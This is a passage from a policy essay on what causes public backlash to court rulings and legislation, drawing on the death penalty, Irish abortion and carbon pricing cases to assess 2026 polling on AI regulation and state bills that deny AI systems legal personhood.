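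The industrial carbon price was less exposed to public anger because no household received a bill for it. Some firms also had a financial reason to want it kept. Under the federal system, a plant pays only for emissions above its industry's benchmark, and a plant that stays below the benchmark earns credits it can sell. If the price is repealed, those credits become worthless, and part of the firm's spending on cutting emissions is wasted.

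That protection has limits. Saskatchewan set its own industrial carbon price to zero on the day the consumer charge ended. In a poll reported by the Western Standard, 69% of the province's residents supported the decision. The Canadian Taxpayers Federation, which campaigns for lower taxes, released the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But the poll suggests that the industrial price had escaped public anger mainly because people rarely thought about it, and that such a rule has few public defenders when a government decides to drop it.

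## What makes backlash more likely, and can the way of deciding reduce it?

The best-known cases of backlash are a biased sample, because people remember them for the strength of the reaction, and few people write histories of rulings that hardly anyone noticed. Jamie Harris's *Is the US Supreme Court a Driver of Social Change or Driven by it?* (2019) is a useful check because it is a broader review, covering 121 books, papers and other works. Harris wrote it for the Sentience Institute, which studies social movements mainly to help campaigners for farmed animals.

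### What the 121 works suggest

Harris gave each work a score from −5 to +5 on every question it had evidence about. The score represents how confident a reader should be, from that work alone, that the answer is "yes". A score of +5 means 100%, +1 means 60%, −1 means 40% and −5 means 0%. Harris then added up the scores and used judgement to choose a final probability, allowing for weaknesses in the research and for how plausible the answer seemed. The estimates below are for an average issue that is highly salient and politically polarised.

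| Question | Final estimate | Works | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do rulings move public opinion their way? | 62.5% | 31 | +9.5 |
| Do they polarise opinion? | 45% | 17 | −1.25 |
| Do they cause a backlash by movements or legislatures? | 55% | 15 | +2.5 |
| Does greater public support beforehand reduce that backlash? | 82.5% | 4 | +5.5 |
| Does a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote help? | 80% | 6 | +3.75 |
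| Does wider awareness of a ruling enlarge its effects? | 85% | 13 | +4.75 |
| Does earlier attention to the issue shrink the effect on opinion? | 80% | 6 | +2.75 |

Harris uses "backlash" to mean efforts to overturn a ruling or work against it, so the 55% concerns countermobilisation. It is the probability that a good study would detect any effect, however small, not the share of rulings that provoke a backlash.

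The evidence is also too thin to support figures this precise, and Harris warns against reading confidence into the decimals. The 15 works on backlash have an average score of +0.17, equivalent to confidence of just under 52%. Several weak studies that agree are stronger evidence than one, but these barely lean either way. The 82.5% figure for prior support rests on four works, none of which came from Harris's systematic search.

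Harris adds that legislators reverse perhaps fewer than 5% of rulings. The calculation compares 2.8 reversals by Congress with 71 Supreme Court opinions a year, which gives 4%. But the 2.8 appears to be an average for each two-year Congress, which would make the rate about 2%. Either figure covers only rulings on the meaning of statutes, not constitutional rulings such as *Roe*.

An average over all rulings is also a poor guide to controversial ones. In one study that Harris cites, Congress took some action in 92% of cases where a ruling had aroused the public, and in 12% of the others. "Some action" includes steps far short of a reversal, but the gap supports the idea that public awareness makes a large difference.

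### The death penalty after 1972

*Furman v. Georgia* is a good test of whether prior support protects a ruling. In June 1972 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down existing death penalty laws because they gave juries no guidance on when to impose a death sentence. The Marshall Project's *It's Been 40 Years Since the Supreme Court Tried to Fix the Death Penalty* (2016) calls the Court "splintered".

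According to Gallup (2006), 50% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder in March 1972 and 41% opposed it. By November, after the *Furman* ruling, 57% were in favour and 32% against. Support reached 66% in April 1976 and was still 65% thirty years later. It had stayed between 49% and 54% from 1967 until the ruling, so the rise does not look like the continuation of a trend. Of the rulings considered so far, *Furman* is the most likely to have caused a mass opinion backlash.

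But politicians were also campaigning on the issue at the time. *The Death Penalty's Strange Career*, in The Wilson Quarterly, recounts that President Nixon asked the FBI for examples of killers who had murdered again after their release. In November 1972 Californians voted two to one to restore the death penalty, but they were responding to a ruling by their own state's supreme court. Fear of crime may have contributed too. Support peaked at 80% in 1994, too late to attribute to *Furman* alone.

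Within four years of *Furman*, Congress and at least 35 states had responded by passing new death penalty laws. The Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976), and three of the justices cited this legislation as evidence that the death penalty did not offend contemporary standards of decency. The scale of the opposition to *Furman* had helped to change the law.

Prior support does not explain the shift in opinion well. About four in ten Americans agreed with the Court before *Furman*, and only about a quarter of Iowans agreed with their court before it allowed same-sex marriage, yet it was in Iowa that opinion moved towards the ruling. Harris gives only a 47.5% chance that prior support improves a ruling's effect on opinion. The higher estimate, 82.5%, is for movements and legislatures. Even there, majority support did not stop opponents of *Roe* from organising.

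The close vote in *Furman* fits Harris's finding on unanimity, but other cases do not. *Brown v. Board of Education* and Iowa's marriage ruling were both unanimous, yet *Brown* met massive resistance and three of the Iowa judges lost their seats. Harris relies partly on experiments, which can show that unanimity improves people's view of a ruling but not that it restrains an organised campaign against the ruling.

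The death penalty in 1972 is also a caution for anyone who expects the public to catch up with a decision. Support had fallen from 68% in 1953 to 42% in 1966, and *The Death Penalty Returns*, a textbook chapter, suggests that two of the Supreme Court justices could reasonably have expected the decline to continue.

### Narrow rulings, local trials and review dates

One common proposal is for courts to decide as little as possible. *Roe's Backlash* (2008), a guest post on the legal blog Balkinization, argues that the main cause of backlash is a ruling that misses the compromise most voters would accept. It cites a 1970s poll in which 64% favoured a right to abortion in the first trimester and 26% in the second. In an AI case, a court could follow the proposal by holding a company to a contract its AI agent made, without deciding whether the agent could own anything.

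*Furman* shows a limit of this advice. The ruling was fairly narrow, since it left states free to write death penalty laws that gave juries more guidance, and they did. The legal fight was much shorter than the one over *Roe* because supporters of abolition lost. A narrow ruling gives its opponents a lawful way to respond, which may prevent decades of conflict without helping the decision survive.

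Broad rulings have a different weakness. According to the same post, *Roe* let politicians oppose abortion knowing that the courts would block any ban they passed. They could please abortion opponents without having to answer for a ban that took effect.

Another option is to begin in a few states. Kevin Schneider, then head of the Nonhuman Rights Project, which sues to win rights for animals, told Harris there was "real value" in building a case from the ground up in state courts. State judges develop the common law, which is law built from earlier rulings, so they have more freedom to recognise a new kind of right. Schneider thought national campaigns sometimes backfired, perhaps because they got ahead of public opinion.

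Same-sex marriage offers some support for local trials, since other states could see the results in Massachusetts first. But the Hawaii case had already led dozens of states to consider bans. A local trial calms people only if they believe it will stay local, which is harder to believe about software that companies sell nationwide.

Legislators can also give a disputed rule a review date or an expiry date. Either could make the rule easier to accept, because the losing side knows when it will get another chance to change it. A rule with a review date stays in force if legislators do nothing, whereas one with an expiry date lapses unless they renew it, so opponents can end it just by causing delay. Firms that expect a rule to lapse may also put off investing in compliance, and that investment is one of the main ways a law gains defenders. These points are inferred from incentives, and comparing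 similar rules with and without such dates would give stronger evidence.

### Ireland's citizens' assembly

Ireland tried a more ambitious method by having ordinary citizens study abortion before the country voted on it. *The Death of Conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) explains that the constitutional ban these citizens considered was a response to the US ruling in *Roe*. Conservatives feared that Irish judges might follow it, so they campaigned for the ban, which voters approved in 1983 by 66.9% to 33.1%.

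The ban did not work quite as its supporters intended. In 1992 the Irish Supreme Court ruled, in the case of a pregnant 14-year-old who had been raped, that the ban allowed abortion when the woman's life was at risk, including from suicide. Voters twice rejected government proposals to remove suicide as a ground. American legislators who write exclusion bills face a similar risk, since courts will interpret the wording in situations nobody has foreseen.

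The citizens' assembly began work on abortion in November 2016. Its chair described the process to a committee of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2017). A polling company recruited 99 members at random, within quotas for age, sex, social class and region. Over five weekends they heard from 25 experts, 17 campaign groups and six women whom the ban had affected. The public sent more than 13,000 submissions.

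The members then voted in stages. First, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional provision unchanged. Next, 56% chose to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 57% wanted the new text to leave abortion to parliament. Finally, 64% said that abortion without restriction as to reasons should be lawful, subject to time limits. These votes were advisory. A parliamentary *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution* recommended in December 2017 that Ireland remove the ban, and voters did so on 25 May 2018, with 66% in favour on a turnout of 64%.

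Some of this success probably came from the assembly. Elkink and colleagues found in an exit poll that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal. But these people may have followed the issue more closely and favoured repeal already. Age and church attendance mattered more than knowing about the assembly. Weekly church attendance had fallen from 90% in 1973 to 30% in the exit poll.

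Opinion had also changed before the assembly met. *Campaigns, Mobilisation, and Composition Effects in the 2018 Irish Abortion Referendum* (Cunningham, O'Malley and Quinlan, 2025) collected surveys that asked people to place themselves on a scale from 0 (a total ban) to 10 (abortion freely available).

| Year | Near a total ban (0–2) | In between (3–7) | Near free availability (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
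| 2002 | 33.5% | 38.2% | 23.4% |
| 2007 | 27.0% | 40.8% | 26.7% |
| 2011 | 15% | 50% | 27% |
| 2016 | 15% | 44% | 35% |
| 2018 | 18% | 41% | 40% |

Support for a total ban fell most before 2011. The 2018 survey used slightly different wording and covered only people who voted, so the small changes after 2016 may not be real. O'Malley, one of the researchers, complains in *Elite Bandwagoning and Withdrawal* that people focus on the assembly and ignore years of work by activists. Much of that work followed the 2012 death of Savita Halappanavar, a pregnant woman whose doctors may have withheld treatment because of the ban.

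The assembly's main effect may have been on politicians. Cunningham and colleagues describe a sense that it showed them they could support a more liberal law without committing political suicide. All the main party leaders backed repeal, so its opponents had no large party to lead them. If countermobilisation depends on leaders and money, as it did in Iowa, this lack of leadership may have mattered more than any change in voters' views.

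Citizens' assemblies have not reliably led to successful referendums. Similar assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario led to referendums that failed. In Ireland, a later assembly recommended changing the constitution's provisions on family and care, and the governing parties and the main opposition party supported the amendments that followed. In March 2024, voters rejected the amendment to broaden the definition of the family by 68% to 32%, and the one on care within families by 74% to 26%. However, the government had written its own wording, so voters were not judging exactly what the assembly had proposed.

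Early support can also collapse during a campaign. Polls showed voters in favour of legalising divorce before Ireland's 1986 referendum, but opponents got them thinking about wives who might be left in poverty when their husbands remarried, and the proposal lost. An assembly gives 99 people time to examine such arguments, but everyone else hears them from the campaigns.

### Whether to wait

The practical reason to wait is that a movement needs to be strong enough to defend what it wins. Harris advises campaigners not to seek radical change in court until they can respond to hostile bills, and thinks a more sympathetic public would reduce the danger. But Harris also estimates that rulings change fewer minds once an issue has become familiar, so if a court waits for support to grow, opponents may have made up their minds by then too.

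Waiting also leaves the harm in place, and support may not turn into law, as the stalled abortion reforms before *Roe* showed. Greenhouse and Siegel ask whether people should avoid claiming a right for fear of conflict, and answer that "it depends" on the drawbacks and benefits in each case.

Daniel Rice, writing in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2023, wants judges to consider how later generations will judge a ruling, because people eventually forget the legal reasoning and remember the injustice. Rice's model is Justice Harlan, who predicted in 1896 that the Supreme Court's approval of racial segregation would come to seem as pernicious as its earlier defence of slavery. But judges can misread the future, as they may have done in *Furman*. Rice accepts that courts achieve little with rulings that most Americans would find absurd. Many might see a ruling that software can own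 money that way.

Post and Siegel go further and argue that backlash can be good for a democracy. In their view, the Constitution has authority because Americans regard it as their own. People who attack a ruling as a betrayal of the Constitution still treat the Constitution as binding, and their arguments about its meaning help keep it legitimate. Courts can also learn from these arguments. In the 1970s, Americans fought over the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned sex discrimination. The amendment failed, but the debate revealed points of agreement about women's equality, and the Supreme Court used them to develop rules that won wide support.

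Post and Siegel admit that judges who seem to give in to pressure may lose the public's confidence. They also accept that some rules, such as those for how Congress passes a law, mainly need to be settled so that everyone can follow them. Many AI rules are probably like this. A company that must report dangerous failures gains little from a long public argument about the report's format, but an argument about AI rights might help people work out what they believe.

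Their theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe how legitimate the Constitution would have been with less conflict. The benefits it describes are also for the whole political system, while the harms fall on particular people, and someone who loses a right for twenty years may take little comfort from the quality of the debate.

### Rules that people can recognise and challenge

If conflict is likely anyway, governments can still try to make decisions that the losing side will accept as legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that safe and accurate AI will not be enough, because people also ask who had the right to set the rules. Abiri recommends that institutions the public already recognises, such as legislatures and agencies, write the important rules and explain their reasons in terms people can follow. Anyone affected should be able to get an impartial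 review and a remedy. Abiri also proposes scheduled rounds of amendment and a right to petition for changes, with officials required to respond.

Research on how people react to authorities supports part of this. People are more willing to accept a decision they dislike if they have had a say and received a clear explanation. In a study from China that Abiri cites, putting a policy into legal form made it seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Fair treatment had a larger effect. The study is also a reason for caution, because it suggests that good procedure can win acceptance for a bad rule. A fair hearing is also more likely to satisfy an ordinary user than a company or campaign group that expects to gain from repeal.

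### Conditions to check for an AI decision

The evidence suggests asking these questions about any proposed ruling, statute or regulation on AI:

1. How many people already accept the result, and do they care about it as much as its opponents do?
2. Would a more limited decision solve the immediate problem and leave most people satisfied?
3. Who will notice a cost, and will they also notice what they get in return?
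4. Does a major party, an industry or a well-funded group stand to gain from a fight?
5. Can opponents get one part changed without having to destroy the whole rule?
6. How will most people first hear about the decision, and from whom?

The fourth question probably deserves the most weight, because organised opponents appear in so many of the cases. The fifth has the least direct evidence.

Even good answers may mislead, because AI differs from the earlier disputes in ways that affect how opinion changes. No human group is claiming AI rights for itself. Gay people could campaign, donate and vote, and in Iowa their friends and relatives were among those whose support grew most. An AI system can do none of this for itself, and a company that spoke for it might seem to be protecting its profits. Animals are a closer comparison. Harris puts the chance of backlash at 40% for rulings on farmed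 animals, compared with 55% for polarised issues in general, but this is again a judgement rather than a count of cases.

AI also changes within months. By Ura's averages, public opinion takes more than two years to recover from a Supreme Court ruling. Ireland took 22 months to go from appointing its assembly's chair to holding the referendum. The facts of pregnancy stayed the same during that time, but an assembly on AI agents might give advice on systems people no longer used.

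Most people also had views on abortion and the death penalty long before the rulings. Opinion on AI rights and liability is less settled, which makes reactions harder to predict and limits what deliberation can do. The Irish assembly helped politicians see a majority that already existed, but there may not yet be a majority on many questions about AI.

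## How far apart are AI law and public opinion now?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI than they have. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of 2,980 people in a University of Southern California survey that October thought government was doing too little to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66% want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. People agree much less about who should write the rules and which uses of AI are acceptable.

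### What Americans tell pollsters

The table adds two other polls from 2026. The Annenberg survey, from early in the year, covered 1,330 people. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, covered 2,140 adults.

| Poll | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government does too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 53% |
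| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research, October | Wants more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, October | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |

In the USC survey, 73% of people who used AI every day said government was doing too little to regulate it, only slightly below the 76% among people who never used it.

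In Pew's February survey, 67% of Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Other polls suggest that people would prefer a regulator more independent of politicians. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, and Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry.

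It is harder to tell how strongly people feel. In a Fox News poll in May, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. But the question was only about AI, so voters didn't have to rank it against other issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters in the November midterm elections considered the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues. Support for AI regulation may be broad but shallow, like white Northerners' support for *Brown v. Board of Education*.

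The answer can also depend on which alternative a pollster offers. *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules, reports a poll on banning a local data centre. If the data centre would operate without any AI-specific rules, 57% of voters wanted to ban it. If it would have to meet standards on matters such as safety and transparency, 38% wanted a ban and 47% preferred to let it go ahead. Offering rules as an alternative thus removed a third of the support for the ban (19 points of 57). A legislator who saw only the first result might pass a ban when rules would have satisfied many of its apparent supporters.

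### What kind of regulation people choose

Pollsters rarely ask people to make trade-offs, but Gallup did in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. It found that 80% of Americans wanted government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules.

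Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same preference with a conjoint experiment. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries through online panels. Each person chose between two proposals for regulating AI nine times, three times each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (protecting people from harm or promoting innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and where they would apply (nationally or internationally).

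People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Government authorship and international scope each added only about 3 points. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety over innovation in direct comparisons, because both proposals had the same aim in three-sevenths of the pairs. Where the aims differed, the gap works out to about 21 points (12 ÷ (4/7)), or roughly 60% to 40%.

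That split is still much closer than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Gallup surveyed only Americans, and its alternative to safety was fewer rules. In the experiment, people who chose innovation still got a regulation with a different purpose, and some may have thought it would keep them safe enough. Even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, which suggests that most people would accept several forms of regulation.

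The countries differed most on who should regulate and at what level.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
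| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Americans also worry about AI more than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew Research Center surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). It reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life in June 2025. Pew found that this share was 52% a year later, up from 37% in 2021. American polls are therefore a poor guide to how people elsewhere would react to a decision on AI.

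The people most likely to write AI rules may also want something different from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, but a stronger preference for government over technology firms. The researchers say this fits other surveys, including Pew's 2025 comparison of AI experts with the public. Their own comparison was exploratory and did not define the elite group by AI expertise, so it is only indirect evidence of a gap between experts and the public.

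### Which uses of AI people accept

People can want AI regulated without agreeing on which uses the law should allow. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 589 Americans about 100 uses. Each person judged 12 of them, so each use received about 70 ratings. Participants first marked whether a use was risky, created a benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural or reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. The averages ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

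The researchers predicted the average rating of each use from the share of people who had ticked each description, using an equation fitted to the other 99 uses. These predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation between uses, compared with 69.6% when they used only risk and benefit. For the 40 uses by organisations, the fitted equation was:

acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risk + 1.05 × benefit − 2.27 × dishonesty − 2.62 × unnaturalness − 0.99 × reduced accountability

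Each quality is a share between 0 and 1. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants, and 50% of people call this risky, 60% beneficial, 40% dishonest and 30% unnatural, while 40% say it reduces accountability. The predicted rating is 3.64, just below the neutral score of 4. If a law made the company tell applicants about the AI, and the share who called the practice dishonest fell to 10%, the predicted rating would rise to 4.32. Rules on testing and liability might also reduce worries about risk and accountability. Unnaturalness has the largest coefficient in the equation, but it is harder to think of a rule that would make a use of AI seem less unnatural.

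The equation describes differences between uses, so it can't prove that changing one quality would change people's judgement. The 91.4% figure also overstates how well the qualities predict acceptability, because the same people rated both, and someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad description on the list. When Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, the qualities accounted for 46.6% of the variation. A legislator could still use them to help guess which uses will cause trouble, but would make many more mistakes.

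People with experience of a particular use tended to find it more acceptable. The typical correlation between experience and acceptance was 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations, where people may have had no choice about taking part. The uses that people had most experience of were also the most widely accepted. Opposition might therefore fade as AI spreads, as it did with seat belts, but the survey took place at a single time, and people may simply try the uses they already approve of. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI became less favourable in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. The USC survey also found demand for rules even among daily users.

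### Opponents whom no safeguard would satisfy

Some people oppose a use of AI because they expect it to go wrong, while others think it is wrong however well it works. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports several studies that tried to tell the two groups apart. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of Americans were opposed. Most opponents gave answers typical of a moral conviction. They said their view did not depend on the consequences or on how much people used the AI, and that this view should apply everywhere. If "most" means more than half, people with such views made up at least 3% of the public for the least opposed use and at least 22% for the most opposed. In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth use studied.

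People who say nothing would change their mind may not act that way, so the researchers invited some participants back, one group after 75 days and another after 573 days, and gave them a task in which using AI was to their advantage. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less.

This matters for compromise because the usual concessions address consequences. A legislator can offer human review to someone who fears that an AI judge will make mistakes. But a more accurate AI judge does nothing for someone who believes that only a human should pass sentence, and that person may object as much to a pilot in one court as to a national programme. Moral opponents also tended to give practical reasons for their position, so a regulator could answer every objection they raised and find them still opposed. These people may prefer a ban on AI in a few activities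 to strict standards everywhere.

There may not be many activities where people object to AI however well it performs. *Performance or Principle*, a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley on 940 occupations, separated objections that fade as AI improves from those that don't. Most resistance to AI in jobs was the kind that fades. Harvard's D3 research institute lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among the few occupations where people rejected AI even if it was better, faster and cheaper.

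*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* suggests a broader problem, since one general attitude toward AI best explained people's responses to different uses. The two findings are compatible if a minority dislikes almost every use of AI and most other people object to only a few. That minority could still matter a great deal, because a campaign against a decision would recruit committed opponents first.

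### Has AI become a partisan issue?

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, by 13 to 24 points in the four polls above, but most Republicans gave the same answer as most Democrats in all four. In the early 2026 Annenberg survey, 22% of each party said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as President Trump, while the parties agreed far less on other issues. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left–right ideology made no difference to support for regulation. However, they measured ideology with questions about economic policy across seven countries, which could easily miss loyalty to an American party.

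Views on more specific questions have started to divide along party lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People's beliefs about who would gain or lose from AI matched their party preferences. Those who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred policies to help workers adapt. Pew Research Center reports that Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' argument that people judge policy by which party holds the White House.

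The 2026 elections made AI a campaign issue. In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding the industry to account. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The most common theme was that technology companies and data centres raised the cost of living or corrupted politics, so voters heard relatively little about AI safety.

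AI companies also spent heavily through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Before election day, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that these committees were changing tactics because of hostility from both parties. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money still lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost.

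*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. That anger may have helped them in some places, but the defeats of Republicans backed by AI money are weak evidence that voters punished candidates over AI. Democrats did well overall, so some of those Republicans would have lost even without that money. Most voters also said that other issues mattered more.

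Polls differed on whether Democrats had an advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that they had a significant one among voters in September. In AP-NORC's poll of all adults that month, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. Politicians now attack each other over AI, but their voters still mostly agree that government should regulate it. That agreement may not last, because the parties' voters divided over abortion years after their politicians did.

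### Is the anger about too little regulation?

American AI safety rules don't go as far as the public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the European Union's approach fits public preferences best, and that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, fits them worse than the European or Chinese approach, even among Americans. In *Furman* and the early marriage cases, by contrast, courts went further than most people wanted.

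Before the elections, Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) argued that public alarm would lead to new rules and reverse the industry's recent gains in Washington, among them Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. If people are angry about a lack of rules, they should prefer regulation to prohibition. The AI Policy Institute's figures support this. Voters chose mandatory standards over an outright ban by 66% to 21%, and over no regulation by 78% to 8%.

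Demand for regulation should also be lower where governments already regulate more, but the evidence is mixed. Support for regulation was somewhat lower in Germany, where the EU's AI law applies, than in Britain or the United States. But it was among the highest in China, where the state already plays a large part in governing AI. These comparisons are a weak test because Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", and people who are content with strict rules would also say yes.

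Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, doubt that the anger has a clear target. They point out that protesters' posters show everything from killer robots and surveillance cameras to figures on the water that chatbots use. In their view, "AI" covers so many different technologies that the reaction resembles a moral panic, and laws aimed at "AI" as a whole will fail. They are probably right that some of the anger has little to do with safety rules. In the USC survey, 71% of people did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, and a law on testing AI models would not address that distrust.

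But people also support specific measures. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults would make AI companies publish the results of safety tests, and 80% would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk. These answers probably reflect more than a vague dislike of technology. People may still tolerate less than the answers suggest, since publishing test results requires nothing of them, while blocking a system might take away something they use.

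Lundgren and Tallberg expect rules that match public preferences to last longer, but their experiment measured preferences, not what happens to a law after it passes. A new AI safety law would bring US law closer to what most people say they want, so the public is unlikely to turn against it merely because it exists. Organised opponents could still get it cut back, as Wisconsin's motorcyclists did with a popular helmet law.

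## How might the public react to decisions on AI rights?

American law does not treat any AI system as a person, but legislators in at least a dozen states have tried to stop judges from ever recognising one as such. Hardly anyone has organised against these efforts. Polls show little public demand for AI rights, though Americans disagree about how people should treat an AI that could feel.

### Laws against a right that nobody has

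Idaho's HB 720, the earliest bill to deny AI systems legal personhood, was barely about AI. It became law in 2022 and also covered animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. North Dakota passed a law denying AI personhood in 2023, followed by Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Heather Alexander, who studies the law of personhood, and the Cambridge psychologist Lucius Caviola trace this history in AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) and count such bills in 12 states by September 2026.

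Kentucky is probably the 13th state where a legislator has proposed a bill to deny AI legal personhood. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic state representative, is introducing it. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Oklahoma bill had not become law by September.

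The table gives the main reason that sponsors offered, or the main subject of debate, in seven of the states.

| State | Stage | Main reason or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Opposition to rights for nature and animals |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | The speed of AI's spread |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Fear that people would "weaponize" personhood |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House, 2026 | Companies blaming their AI for accidents |
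| Ohio | Before the legislature, 2026 | The belief that only humans bear God's image |
| Wisconsin | Considered in 2026 | Marriage between humans and AI systems |
| Kentucky | Announced in September 2026 | Criminals using AI as a shield |

Some sponsors also argue that denying AI personhood will protect children from unhealthy attachments to chatbots, though it is hard to see how, since a child can become attached to a chatbot whatever its legal status. The worry that companies could use AI personhood to escape responsibility has the widest appeal. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports this fear among both lawmakers and legal experts, and Buczek (2026), in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, describes the same motive behind the Kentucky bill. A legislator can vote for a bill denying AI personhood on this ground without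 holding any view about souls or legal personhood for rivers, which may explain the lopsided vote in Oklahoma.

Legislators have copied much of the text from one another. The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of 11 kinds of thing that cannot be persons, and take their definitions from Utah's law. Washington's bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river. Its sponsor was attacking that vote, and the list included AI along with the weather and astronomical objects.

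The copying looks like elite-led mobilisation, and there is no sign that voters were demanding these laws. The bills are closer to the "anticipatory backlash" that Turnbull-Dugarte saw in Israel after the American marriage ruling than to a backlash in the strict sense, because no court has yet made the decision they are meant to prevent.

The word "person" was also politically charged in some of these states before AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, points out that the states with AI personhood bans have also adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. Activists there have experience fighting over who counts as a person.

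### How far the marriage bans are a guide

States also banned same-sex marriage before any same-sex couple had married, and they too wanted to limit what judges could decide. But the comparison fails in several ways.

AI systems cannot campaign for themselves as same-sex couples did, so the exclusion bills have met almost no resistance. The main exception is the Nonhuman Rights Project, which has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers, in a case The Regulatory Review describes as pending. An exclusion law that nobody has a reason to challenge could stay in force for decades.

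The four AI laws are ordinary statutes, so they would be much easier to repeal than the state constitutional bans on same-sex marriage that outlasted public support.

There was also no dispute about whether gay people had feelings, whereas it is an open scientific question whether an AI system could have them. Some of the newer bills settle that question by statute. In the Regulatory Review article, Tony Rost agrees that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that none of the laws expires or provides for a scientific review. He suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. Its supporters would lose little if the science had not changed.

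### What Americans think of an AI that could feel

The longest series of polls on this subject is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has run since 2021. "Sentient" here means able to have feelings. The table compares the survey's earliest results with the latest, from the institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026).

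| Statement | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a ban on creating sentient AI | 58% | 69% |
| Sentient AI would deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
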